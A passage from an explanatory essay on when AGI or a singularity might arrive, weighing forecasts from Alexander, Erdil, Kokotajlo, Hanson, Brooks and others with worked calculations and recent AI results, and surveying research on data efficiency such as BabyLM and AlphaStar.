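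The argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that AGI must be far away if it needs a breakthrough. It is a much weaker reason to expect AGI soon, because the formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that one as big as deep learning will take more than 48. The formula also estimates the wait for any advance of a given size, while AGI might need a particular one. For example, the next big idea could be a cheaper way of generating video, which would leave continual learning unsolved.

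Alexander considers the objection that later discoveries might be harder because researchers make the easy ones first. He replies that the number of researchers also grows, which has kept the time between advances roughly constant in most fields, and that AI research is growing unusually fast. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Both could be right, in which case the pace of progress would depend on whether the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

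The other objection is that inventions take time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, and that having done so, they could give a new method enormous computing power straight away. This is plausible for a new way of processing text. A method that learns from physical experience would need robots and data that nobody has yet, and large data centres wouldn't supply them.

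He also doubts that the need will arise while LLMs keep improving with scale. If they stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try the alternatives they already have. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed a possible obstacle raised by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes no further training can turn a language model into a true continual learner. If he is right, the companies couldn't add the missing ability to their existing models, and some of their work so far would be useless.

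Daniel Kokotajlo has another reason for not worrying about the list. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he agrees that current systems learn inefficiently but expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research. Patel now holds a similar view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. Both accept much of the sceptics' diagnosis and differ from the sceptics mainly in expecting machines to make the missing discoveries.

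### Turning a list into a date

Most people who list missing advances don't explain how they use the list to estimate a year. A simple calculation shows how much the estimate depends on whether researchers can work on the problems at the same time.

Suppose AGI needs all six of Bouchard's advances and each takes ten years on average. If each one depends on the one before, the average wait is 60 years, so AGI would arrive in about 2086.

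Now suppose that researchers can work on all six at once. Assume also that the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that an unsolved problem is equally likely to fall in any given year, however long people have already spent on it. With six problems open, the first solution arrives after 10/6 years on average, or about 20 months. Five problems then remain, so the next solution takes another 10/5 years, and so on down to the last problem, which takes ten years by itself. The total is

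10 × (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 24.5 years

This puts AGI in about 2051, 35 years earlier, with the same list of advances and the same difficulty for each. There is a 10% chance that all six advances arrive within 11 years and a 10% chance that they take more than 40. The chance that they all arrive within ten years is about 6%, which fits Bouchard's judgement that AGI is very unlikely that soon.

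When researchers work on the advances in parallel, the number of advances affects the wait less than the average time each one takes. Cutting the number from six to three reduces the average wait from 24.5 years to about 18, while halving the average time per advance reduces it to about 12 and brings AGI forward to around 2039.

Nobody knows the average time between breakthroughs. Alexander's list of landmarks has three advances since 2010, or about one every five years: the transformer in 2017, training chatbots on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. But these ideas were picked in hindsight because they worked, and a problem chosen in advance can stay open much longer. Psychologists described in 1989 how neural networks tend to forget what they knew when they learn something new, and continual learning is still on almost everyone's list of missing breakthroughs.

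The advances are probably not independent. A system that generalised well would presumably need less data too, so one discovery might remove two items from the list. But reliable planning may have to wait for a good world model, which would push the total back towards 60 years. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, is often said to have estimated that human-level AI was five to 500 years away, and with this much uncertainty, a range about that wide may be appropriate.

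### Erdil's case for slow automation

The calculation covers only the time until the last discovery. Somebody would still have to turn it into machines that do people's jobs, and Erdil thinks this will be the slow part. He explained why in an essay Epoch AI published in 2025. At the time, his median estimate for automating all remote work (work people can do from home on a computer) was about twenty years away, and he gave it roughly a 30% chance of happening within ten.

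No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil extends the trend in the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. His threshold is the amount the world pays people for remote work. In the United States, labour earns about 60% of national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The American economy is a quarter of the world's, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs.

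If Nvidia's revenue had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it usually does in fast-growing industries. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom. In his preferred forecast for AI, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

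That assumption makes an enormous difference. Suppose revenue has to double seven more times and the next doubling takes a year. At a constant growth rate, seven doublings take seven years. If growth slows by 30% after each one, they take

1 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.7² + … + 1/0.7⁶ ≈ 26 years

If the growth rate halves after each doubling, as it does when revenue rises by the same number of dollars every year, they take 127. Erdil's conclusion that automation is decades away therefore depends on some slowdown, but not on the exact 30% figure. One reader of the essay objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI rather than what AI produces. The objection is fair because a company can buy chips for years without replacing anyone.

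He also estimated the hardware needed, assuming that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. By that measure, Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 together equalled about four million brains. After twenty years of falling prices, with spending reaching $10 trillion a year, the world would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. Erdil considered this a natural point for AI to overtake human work in economic importance. His estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but on his growth path that would move the date by less than five years.

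AI might need much less hardware than this if it worked far more efficiently than people do. Erdil doubts that it will at first, because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks evolution has made easy for people are hard to automate. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but in 2025 OpenAI's Deep Research agent was less than ten times faster at open-ended research. Erdil expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it takes on tasks that suit human brains better.

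The fall in AI prices since then weakens Erdil's argument. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance drops about 13-fold a year, as Epoch later estimated, an AI that costs as much as a human worker when it first manages a job will be much cheaper a year later. The argument still applies to the newest and hardest tasks, but perhaps only briefly to each one.

In the debate with Kokotajlo in November 2026, Patel gave Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, about five years earlier than the date implied by Erdil's essay. Much of Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. Erdil puts the chance of that in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

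If there is a 20% chance of an explosion by about 2029, and it would lead to full automation well before 2040, then all other scenarios need to add only 30 percentage points to put Erdil's median at 2040. Without an early explosion, he must therefore give full automation by 2040 a chance of less than 40%. His typical slow scenario runs past 2040, and his median is as early as it is partly because he takes the fast scenario seriously.

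In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil found it quite plausible that the world economy would begin to grow explosively once AI had automated much of it, because machines could then build more chips, power stations and factories. He thinks this broad automation has to come before the singularity, whereas Kokotajlo expects AI to improve explosively inside a few companies before most people's jobs have changed.

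### Predictions due by the end of 2027

Some of this disagreement will be easier to judge in a year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop.

Gary Marcus's ten-task bet with Miles Brundage also ends in December 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, while Marcus risks $2,000. Some of the tasks test everyday competence, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game within hours. Others are extremely demanding, including producing a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality scientific discovery, all with little or no human help. Another is to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language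 into a form a computer can check.

Marcus made his count of at most two successes in August 2026, and mathematical results since then have improved Brundage's position. Zvi reports in *AI #189* (2026) that OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in October, using an average of about three hours of computing per question. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, Zvi reports in *AI #196* (2026).

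A model that can do this can probably also convert ordinary published proofs, but the bet requires it to handle arbitrary ones. The discovery task is harder to judge because mathematics has no Nobel prize and Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The October solutions, though, seem to have needed much less human help. A generous judge might now count both tasks as done, which would bring the total to four at most.

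The bet will be a fair test of how broad AI's abilities have become, but it won't settle when AGI will arrive. An AI could automate most AI research and never write a good novel, or pass eight of the tasks without being able to learn on the job. Brundage can't win on mathematics alone, because he can lose only two tasks. In late November, Zvi still thought AI was "remarkably bad" at writing, so those two may be the book and the screenplay.

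## The view that centuries or a millennium remain, or that no date can be given

A few experts expect AI's weaknesses to last for centuries. Most of their estimates predate the models that now solve famous problems in mathematics, and are usually for human-level AI rather than a singularity. Others refuse to give a date because they think nobody can predict scientific discoveries.

### Who has said centuries

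In 2017 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain, and published their answers in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*. Robin Hanson, the economist who studied growth modes, gave one of the two unusually long estimates. He said it would take a century or so if engineers managed to build brain emulations, which are working software copies of human brains. Without them, he expected it to take two to four centuries.

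Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former chief technical officer of the robot maker iRobot, estimated that machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans" would take well over 100 years, "maybe many hundred". He thought a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog might take 50 to 100 years. Because he added consciousness to the question, his estimate is hard to compare with anyone else's. An AI could perhaps do every job in the economy without being conscious, and scientists have no agreed test for consciousness.

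Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, wrote in January 2012 that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence". In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, he joked that the pop duo Zager and Evans, whose 1969 hit puts humanity's milestones between the years 2525 and 9595, were probably closer to the truth than believers in a 2045 singularity. His reason was that neuroscientists had mapped the whole nervous system of a tiny roundworm and still couldn't explain how it "thinks", let alone how a human brain does.

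That reason assumes that engineers must understand the brain before they can match it. *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind* (Hurt, 2022) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who replies that building aeroplanes turned out to be easier than working out how birds fly. Language models support his point, since nobody copied them from the wiring of a brain and their own developers can't fully explain how they work.

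IEEE Spectrum's 2008 singularity issue contains older statements about the singularity itself. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries, because he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than its believers supposed. Jeff Hawkins said that runaway growth in machine intelligence would never happen, partly because growth always runs into resource limits. But he also expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quickly, so his view is compatible with an early date for AGI.

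None of these people gives a figure of about a thousand years. Brooks's "many hundred" might mean that many, and the song's range of 513 to 7,583 years after Shermer's article includes it.

Jensen Huang said that "God AI" would probably arrive on "biblical scales", then corrected this to "galactic scales", according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says "God AI" could exist someday*. He was not talking about AGI or the singularity, but about a system with a supreme command of human language, genomes, proteins, molecules and physics, and he gave no number of years. The remark seems to come from a January 2026 episode of the No Priors podcast, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative*. He was arguing that companies shouldn't wait for such a system before using the AI they have.

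Huang has since said twice that AGI is already here. Tom's Guide covers the first statement in *'I think we've achieved AGI'*, and TechSpot reports that he made the second after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Quoting "biblical scales" as his date for AGI therefore gives the opposite of his view.

### What Hanson and Brooks say now

Hanson later gave a somewhat earlier median date for AGI, roughly 2150, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He was "pretty sure" that AGI wouldn't come within thirty years and said he would be happy to bet on it. He thought brain emulation was slightly more likely than language models to produce AGI first, which helps to explain why this median falls between his two answers from 2017.

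His caution comes partly from experience. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that human-level AI must be near, and left for Silicon Valley to work on it. He was wrong, and he points out that equally impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950.

Hanson prefers to look at what the economy pays for. Far more money goes to people than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. When he wrote, AI's share was very low and rising very slowly.

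Extrapolating from a small share of work can give almost any date. Suppose AI has gone from doing none of the world's paid work to doing 0.5% in ten years. It will reach half of all work in 990 years if it gains another 0.5% every ten years, but in about 13 years if its share doubles every two years.

In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu agreed that extrapolating the automated share of the economy, as Hanson does, would suggest a wait of centuries, but they rejected that conclusion. They preferred to ask how many core abilities AI needs to have a very large economic effect, and how many of those it has gained in the past ten or fifteen years.

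Hanson expects a long wait for AGI, but he agrees with the boldest forecasters that explosive economic growth will soon follow it. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, but the economy can't double that fast because people take decades to raise. If factories could make the workers too, he thinks the economy could double every few months.

He doesn't seem to have changed his mind much. In a later essay, *AI is Acceleration*, he wrote that recent events had taught us little more about AI's effects on society. He gave no new date in that passage, so 2150 remains his clearest estimate.

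Brooks has kept a public record of his forecasts since January 2018 and plans to review it until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that he has been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that remembered long-term context and didn't fall into repetitive patterns. Chatbots met the second condition, but he doesn't think they have met the first.

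He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key paper. He counts language models as that next big thing, but admits he had no idea it would be them.

In July, Brooks left his longest forecasts unchanged in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050.

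Like most of Brooks's forecasts, these give only the earliest date at which something could happen. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" fails only if the event happens before then, so it would be correct if the event came in 2029, in 2300 or never. Brooks's record shows that he is good at spotting promises that companies won't keep on time, but it doesn't support a wait of hundreds of years.

Brooks makes his best argument for slow change in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August. A new research idea typically takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software takes 20 years or more to spread, and technologies that reshaped the world economy took over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. He thinks people get dates wrong because they see fast progress on one of these scales and expect it on the others.

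Even if those periods came one after another, they would total only about 80 or 90 years. To get to "many hundred years", Brooks needs either a long series of ideas that depend on one another or some that take much longer than usual. He gives one example of a slow idea, saying that the research behind today's language models took about sixty years.

### Measuring the share of the distance covered

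Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries comes from a question he began asking in 2012. At a conference on uncertainty in AI, he asked people with twenty years in the field how much of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability their area had covered in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he reports that they roughly agreed with his own guess of 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that at least a century remained, and "maybe a great many centuries, at current rates of progress".

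If a field covers a share *s* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*s* years. That is 200 years if the share is 10% and 400 if it is 5%. Since 20 of those years have already passed, 180 or 380 remain.

Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to more researchers. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers, which varied widely. Two people who worked on constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, thought computers had matched people at it twenty years earlier. At the other extreme, Thore Husfeldt thought work on explanations people can understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance.

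The second column of figures below shows what happens if progress doubles in speed every ten years. After *t* years, a field would be moving 2^(*t*/10) times as fast as today. Adding up its progress over those years gives as much as

14.4 × (2^(*t*/10) − 1)

years at today's speed. If 980 years of work remain at today's speed, 2^(*t*/10) has to reach about 69, which takes only 61 years.

| Share covered in 20 years | Example of someone who gave this answer | Years left at constant speed | Years left if speed doubles every ten years |
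|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Claire Cardie, language processing | 80 | 27 |
| 10% | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 180 | 38 |
| 5% | Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy | 380 | 48 |
| 2% | Nobody | 980 | 61 |
| 1% | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training (less than 1%) | 1,980 | 71 |
| 0.5% | Thore Husfeldt, understandable explanations (less than 0.5%) | 3,980 | 81 |

The method can give a wait of about a thousand years, or several thousand, only if progress never speeds up. Halving the share roughly doubles the wait at constant speed but adds only about ten years with steady acceleration. If progress does accelerate steadily, even a very pessimistic view of past progress gives a date this century or early in the next.

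Progress could also slow down. If its speed halved every ten years, a field would only ever make another 14.4 years' worth of progress at today's speed, and no field in the table would reach human level. The same researchers' answers can therefore give a wait of 61 years, 980 years or forever, depending on whether progress speeds up, holds steady or slows down, which Hanson's main question doesn't measure.

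He did ask separately about acceleration. According to AI Impacts' summary, only one person had noticed any, but its table lists four: one in data analysis, one in language and two in robotics. Two others thought progress had slowed. All four who noticed acceleration answered in 2014 or later, and three dated it to the previous few years, when deep learning was growing rapidly.

AI Impacts asked a larger sample a similar question in its 2016 survey of AI researchers and got a very different result. In that survey, 67% said that progress was accelerating. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates that the researchers' answers put human-level AI 36 years away, in 2056. For those with at least twenty years in their subfield, the figure was 142 years. The same kind of extrapolation in the 2023 survey gave only 19 years.

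If progress had been steady, the length of a researcher's career shouldn't have made much difference. The gap between 36 and 142 years fits with newcomers having seen only the fast recent period, while veterans averaged it with slower decades. It could also mean that veterans are harder to impress, or that they work in older subfields with harder problems. But the fall to 19 years also suggests acceleration, and together these results are a good reason to doubt that progress is steady.

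The distance to human-level AI is also hard to measure. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success makes people realise that human-level AI involves more than they had thought, so the goal seems to move further away. Someone who once considered playing chess to be half of intelligence would now give it almost no credit. Researchers can also have the opposite bias, redefining a field around whatever went well. Hanson tried to avoid this by asking about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. That helps, but there is still no common scale for measuring chess, translation and picking up a cup.

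Hanson also argued in 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that if progress comes in small steps and nobody knows how much research remains, we have no good reason to think we are five years from the end rather than halfway there. He distrusts AI researchers' dates too, because they change so much when the question is rephrased. He is right about this, since two of AI Impacts' own questions produced dates 69 years apart. But the objection applies just as much to his own question about what share of the distance has been covered, which is even more abstract than asking for a year.

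### Seventy years without success

Another method is based only on how long researchers have been trying to build human-level AI, not on what they have achieved. The field got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so they have been trying for 70 years without succeeding.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect after a run of failures. Assume that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that at the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of at least *m* more is

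(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* = 70, this becomes 71/(71 + *m*). The chance falls to one half when *m* is 71, so the median date is 2097. The chance of success within ten years is 12%, and the chance that the wait will exceed a thousand years is 71/1,071, or 6.6%. This is a better reason to take a millennium seriously than any of the named estimates, because it gives that outcome a definite and fairly low probability.

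Scott Alexander uses almost the same formula to estimate when the next AI paradigm will arrive, but he gets much shorter waits because he counts from 2010 or 2017 instead of 1956. A reader who finds only one of these calculations convincing is probably reacting to the starting date.

Shermer also distrusts prophets who place the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes, and he appeals to the Copernican principle that we are not special. One way to quantify this is to assume that the present is a typical moment in the wait for AI, neither near its beginning nor near its end. That assumption yields nearly the same formula as Laplace's rule, which gives only about a one in four chance that the wait will last more than another two centuries. The principle is a fair reason to be suspicious of convenient dates, but it doesn't support Shermer's figure of "centuries".

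The biggest weakness of Laplace's rule is its starting assumption. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Those odds would have seemed reasonable to the field's overconfident founders, but they were too high for such a hard problem.

Tom Davidson developed a fuller version in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. It starts from a much lower chance of success, which Davidson chose by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals. It can also count attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of calendar years.

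The two changes have large and opposite effects. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, then after 70 years of failure the median wait becomes 369 years, and the chance of waiting more than a thousand years rises to 27%. The second calculation keeps Laplace's starting assumption but counts research effort instead of years. If that effort has long doubled every ten years and continues to, the next ten years will contain about as much research as all the years before them, so the median wait falls to roughly ten years.

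A base rate is most useful when nothing else is known about a problem, but much more is known about this one. Laplace's rule treats 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the same as 1974, because both years passed without human-level AI. Each such year moves the rule's median date two years later. A forecaster could reasonably start from the rule's 12% chance of human-level AI in the next ten years, but should then adjust it for what AI has become able to do.

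### Whether anyone can predict a discovery

The physicist David Deutsch rejects attempts to date the singularity. He argues that nobody can predict the content of scientific knowledge that doesn't exist yet, because predicting it would mean already having it. A physicist who could have predicted the content of relativity in 1890, for example, would already have discovered it.

Yarrow Bouchard, who drew up the list of six unsolved problems, applied this argument to AI in reply to the Effective Altruism Forum poll, which offered answers up to 275 years ahead. Bouchard used a website to pick a random number between 1 and 275 and got 133, which gives the year 2158. A second try gave 58, or 2083. Bouchard saw no better method, since we don't yet have the correct theory of intelligence and so can't tell how hard it will be to build one.

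The argument is convincing about the content of future discoveries, but it doesn't rule out estimating their timing. Someone who knows that a friend usually finishes the crossword by evening can be fairly sure the friend will finish today's, without knowing a single answer. Similarly, people can study how often researchers solve problems of a certain kind, and how that rate changes when more researchers work on them. Estimates made this way will be poor if the problem is unlike any earlier one, but they are still possible.

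The Riemann hypothesis is a good test because nobody could have described the proof in advance. The surveyed researchers' median date for AI solving a problem that famous was decades too late, which supports Deutsch's distrust of dates. But the LEAP experts had given such a result better than even odds by 2040. Anyone who planned around those odds was much better prepared than someone who refused to guess, although one success can't show that the odds were right.

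Deutsch's argument also applies only if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. If present methods are enough, the remaining work is mostly engineering and spending, which people forecast routinely. Whether they are enough is uncertain, so a forecaster also has to estimate the probability that they are.

Deutsch's argument also cannot support a late date, because if nobody can tell when a missing idea will arrive, nobody can rule out next year. Yet in the same reply Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, because so many discoveries would have to come in about nine years. That is an extremely confident forecast about future knowledge, which is what Deutsch's argument rules out. Even the earlier calculation for Bouchard's six advances gave about a 6% chance within ten years, 600 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

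### What the AI results of 2026 change

Arguments that assume steady progress now look weakest. In 2013 Claire Cardie's answer implied that computers would match people at language in about 2093. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Kautz thought that work on language had covered 10% of the distance in twenty years. At that speed it would finish in 2196, although he also noted a clear acceleration. Current models still write novels poorly, but they translate, summarise and answer questions well enough that neither date looks reasonable.

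The most impressive system Hanson saw at the 2012 conference wrote one-sentence descriptions of simple videos. Human judges considered 27% of its descriptions true and 8% relevant to what mattered in the video. Only fourteen years later, ordinary chatbots do this far better.

Hanson's point about demonstrations has also weakened. His earlier disappointments came from systems that impressed people and then proved useless outside the laboratory. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 80,000 Hours uses him as an example of how quickly expert opinion changed, but also asks whether 2026 might just be another cycle of hype. The solved mathematical problems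 make that hard to believe, because a computer has checked the Riemann proof, and excitement can't affect that check.

His economic argument has held up better. AI has still had no large effect on employment or total output, and someone who judges it only by what people pay for can fairly say they are still waiting for evidence. But they would probably be among the last to learn of an intelligence explosion inside an AI company.

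When a reader suggested in August that his fifty-year cycles might be shrinking to ten years, Brooks replied that people had made the "this time is different" mistake in all of his examples. He is right that most people who say this are wrong. But by Hanson's estimate, farming and industry each made the economy grow more than a hundred times faster, so it was different both times. Someone who always predicts business as usual will be right nearly every year but will miss the singularity if it comes.

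The new results do little to weaken Brooks's argument about robots. In 2008 he listed four abilities that any true AGI would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100. AI has made enormous progress on the first two. On dexterity, he reported in January that robot hands with fingers had improved very slowly and that learning methods had failed to speed this up. In 2014 the roboticist Aaron Dollar thought twenty years of work on robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human ability, and on Brooks's account that slow pace has continued.

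If robots can't dress an elderly person or carry a parcel up unfamiliar steps, that would slow the automation of physical work and delay any explosion that needs machines to build factories. It would do much less to delay an explosion that happens entirely in software.

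## Data efficiency: whether AI must learn from far fewer examples

Robots improve slowly partly because they have little data to learn from. The internet holds trillions of words, but almost no record of what a hand feels when it picks up a cup. People learn physical skills from far less experience than machines do, and many researchers who expect a long wait for AGI think machines will have to learn from equally little.

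A learner is data-efficient if it needs little data or experience to reach a given level of skill. Unless two learners end up equally skilled, we can infer little about their relative efficiency from how much each one used.

### A child's words and a model's

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Meta trained its 2023 language model Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word, and at that rate Llama 2's training data comes to about 1.5 trillion words, at least 15,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

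Flapping Airplanes, a startup that has raised $180 million to work on this problem, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. By the same arithmetic, the ratio for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be just inside that range.

These ratios compare how much each learner took in, not what it learned. Llama 2's training text also covered tax law, chemistry and programming, which few 13-year-olds know much about. When researchers test grammar alone, the gap can disappear. A test called BLiMP measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50%. One small model in *Reading Without a Reader* scored about 80% after training on roughly 2,300 childhoods' worth of text, while the best entry in a 2023 competition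 scored 85% after training on one childhood's worth.

Besides hearing words, children see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak. Nobody knows how much this would help a machine. In the 2023 competition, the few teams that added pictures, sound or music got no reliable improvement, and Warstadt and colleagues concluded that current networks are bad at combining different kinds of input.

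### How researchers measure it

To compare two training methods, researchers ask how much extra data the worse one would need to catch up. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) sets out the procedure, which starts with an ordinary method and measures its loss for different amounts of data. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fit this curve to the results:

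loss = *A* / *D*^*α* + *E*

Here *D* is the amount of data, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, since nobody can predict every word. *A* and *α* are constants fitted to the data. If a new method reaches a certain loss with *D* tokens, the curve shows how many tokens, *D*′, the ordinary method would need to match it. The gain in data efficiency is *D*′/*D*.

For example, the ordinary method reached a loss of 3.75 with 200 million tokens, and Kim and colleagues estimate that their best method could reach 3.17. In their fits, *E* is about 1.92 and *α* about 0.235, so the part of the loss that more data could remove falls from 1.83 to 1.25, a factor of 1.46. Achieving the same reduction with data alone would take 1.46^(1/0.235), or about five times as much text, which is close to their own figure of 5.17.

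### AlphaStar and the "frozen skills" argument

Critics often point to AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It began by imitating people. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used recordings of 971,000 games by players in the top 22%. A game lasts about ten minutes, so the recordings contain

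971,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 162,000 hours ≈ 18.5 years

of non-stop play. This made AlphaStar better than 84% of ranked players. It then practised against versions of itself for 44 days and finished above 99.8% of them.

Yarrow Bouchard, who compiled the list of six unsolved problems, puts that self-play at 60,000 years. DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at a time for each of 12 agents over 44 days, which comes to about 23,000 years of play at normal speed. Bouchard's figure would be right if the games ran at about two and a half times normal speed. A professional who played eight hours a day for ten years would have about 3.3 years of practice, roughly 1/7,000 of even the lower figure.

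The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaStar because it started with random weights, while a person new to the game already knows what soldiers, walls and ambushes are. Most of AlphaStar's practice also took no human time.

Bouchard concludes that general intelligence means being able to learn quickly, so no collection of slowly learned skills amounts to it, however large. StarCraft players keep inventing strategies. A professional who meets an unfamiliar one may lose a few games and then adapt, but AlphaStar's skills were frozen when training ended. Bouchard expects that AlphaStar would be favored in a best-of-five match but that a person would be favored over a hundred games in a month. DeepMind's results don't settle this, because the final version played only 30 games with each of the game's three races, against people who didn't know their opponent was a machine. Vinyals and colleagues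 acknowledge that this doesn't show how it would do against people who played it repeatedly.

Bouchard adds that the huge supply of text on the internet is an exception. Therapists rarely record their sessions, business deals happen in private, and there may be no video of a factory worker using an unusual tool. If AI needs thousands of times more examples than people do, it will never have enough for jobs like these. The jobs also keep changing, which makes old examples less useful.

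Later events have weakened part of this argument. In late 2025 Bouchard pointed out that language models had not produced one correct new idea in any scientific field, and took this as evidence that they could do little beyond what was in their training data. A year later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The argument is still fairly strong for therapy, because a therapist can't practise on a million patients the way a model can attempt a proof millions of times.

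### What BabyLM found

The BabyLM Challenge began in 2023 and has run every year since. Teams train a model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. More than half of the text the organisers supplied in 2023 was transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children.

The winner scored 0.74 on a combination of language tests. Llama 2 scored 0.71 after training on about 15,000 times as much text, and the organisers' best model, trained on the same text as the winner, scored 0.60. But the winner's lead over Llama 2 came mostly from one test of whether a model picks up grammatical rules or superficial patterns. The two scored almost the same on BLiMP, and Llama 2 did better on a set of language-understanding tasks.

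The winner also went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, or 45 billion words of reading in total. That would be acceptable for a company short of text, since repetition requires only more computing power, but no child learns this way. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include the organisers, conclude that a model can learn robust grammar from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by a method that resembles human learning.

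For the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, the organisers limited models to about ten passes through the training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the main 100-million-word category beat the organisers' baseline models, which included the previous year's winning design. Some entries did about as well as a much larger Llama model on the BLiMP grammar test, but they fell short of both that model and people on the language-understanding tasks.

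The most popular idea, giving the model easy material first as parents do with children, has mostly failed. Changes to the network's design or its training task have worked better. This work was mainly in English, so nobody knows how well the lessons carry over to other languages. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round, which adds a category for English, Dutch and Chinese together.

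### Little data and plenty of computing power

AI companies care about data efficiency for a different reason. Their computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text, so they want to get more out of each word, even if that takes far more computing. Kim and colleagues imitated this situation by limiting themselves to 200 million tokens but setting no limit on computing.

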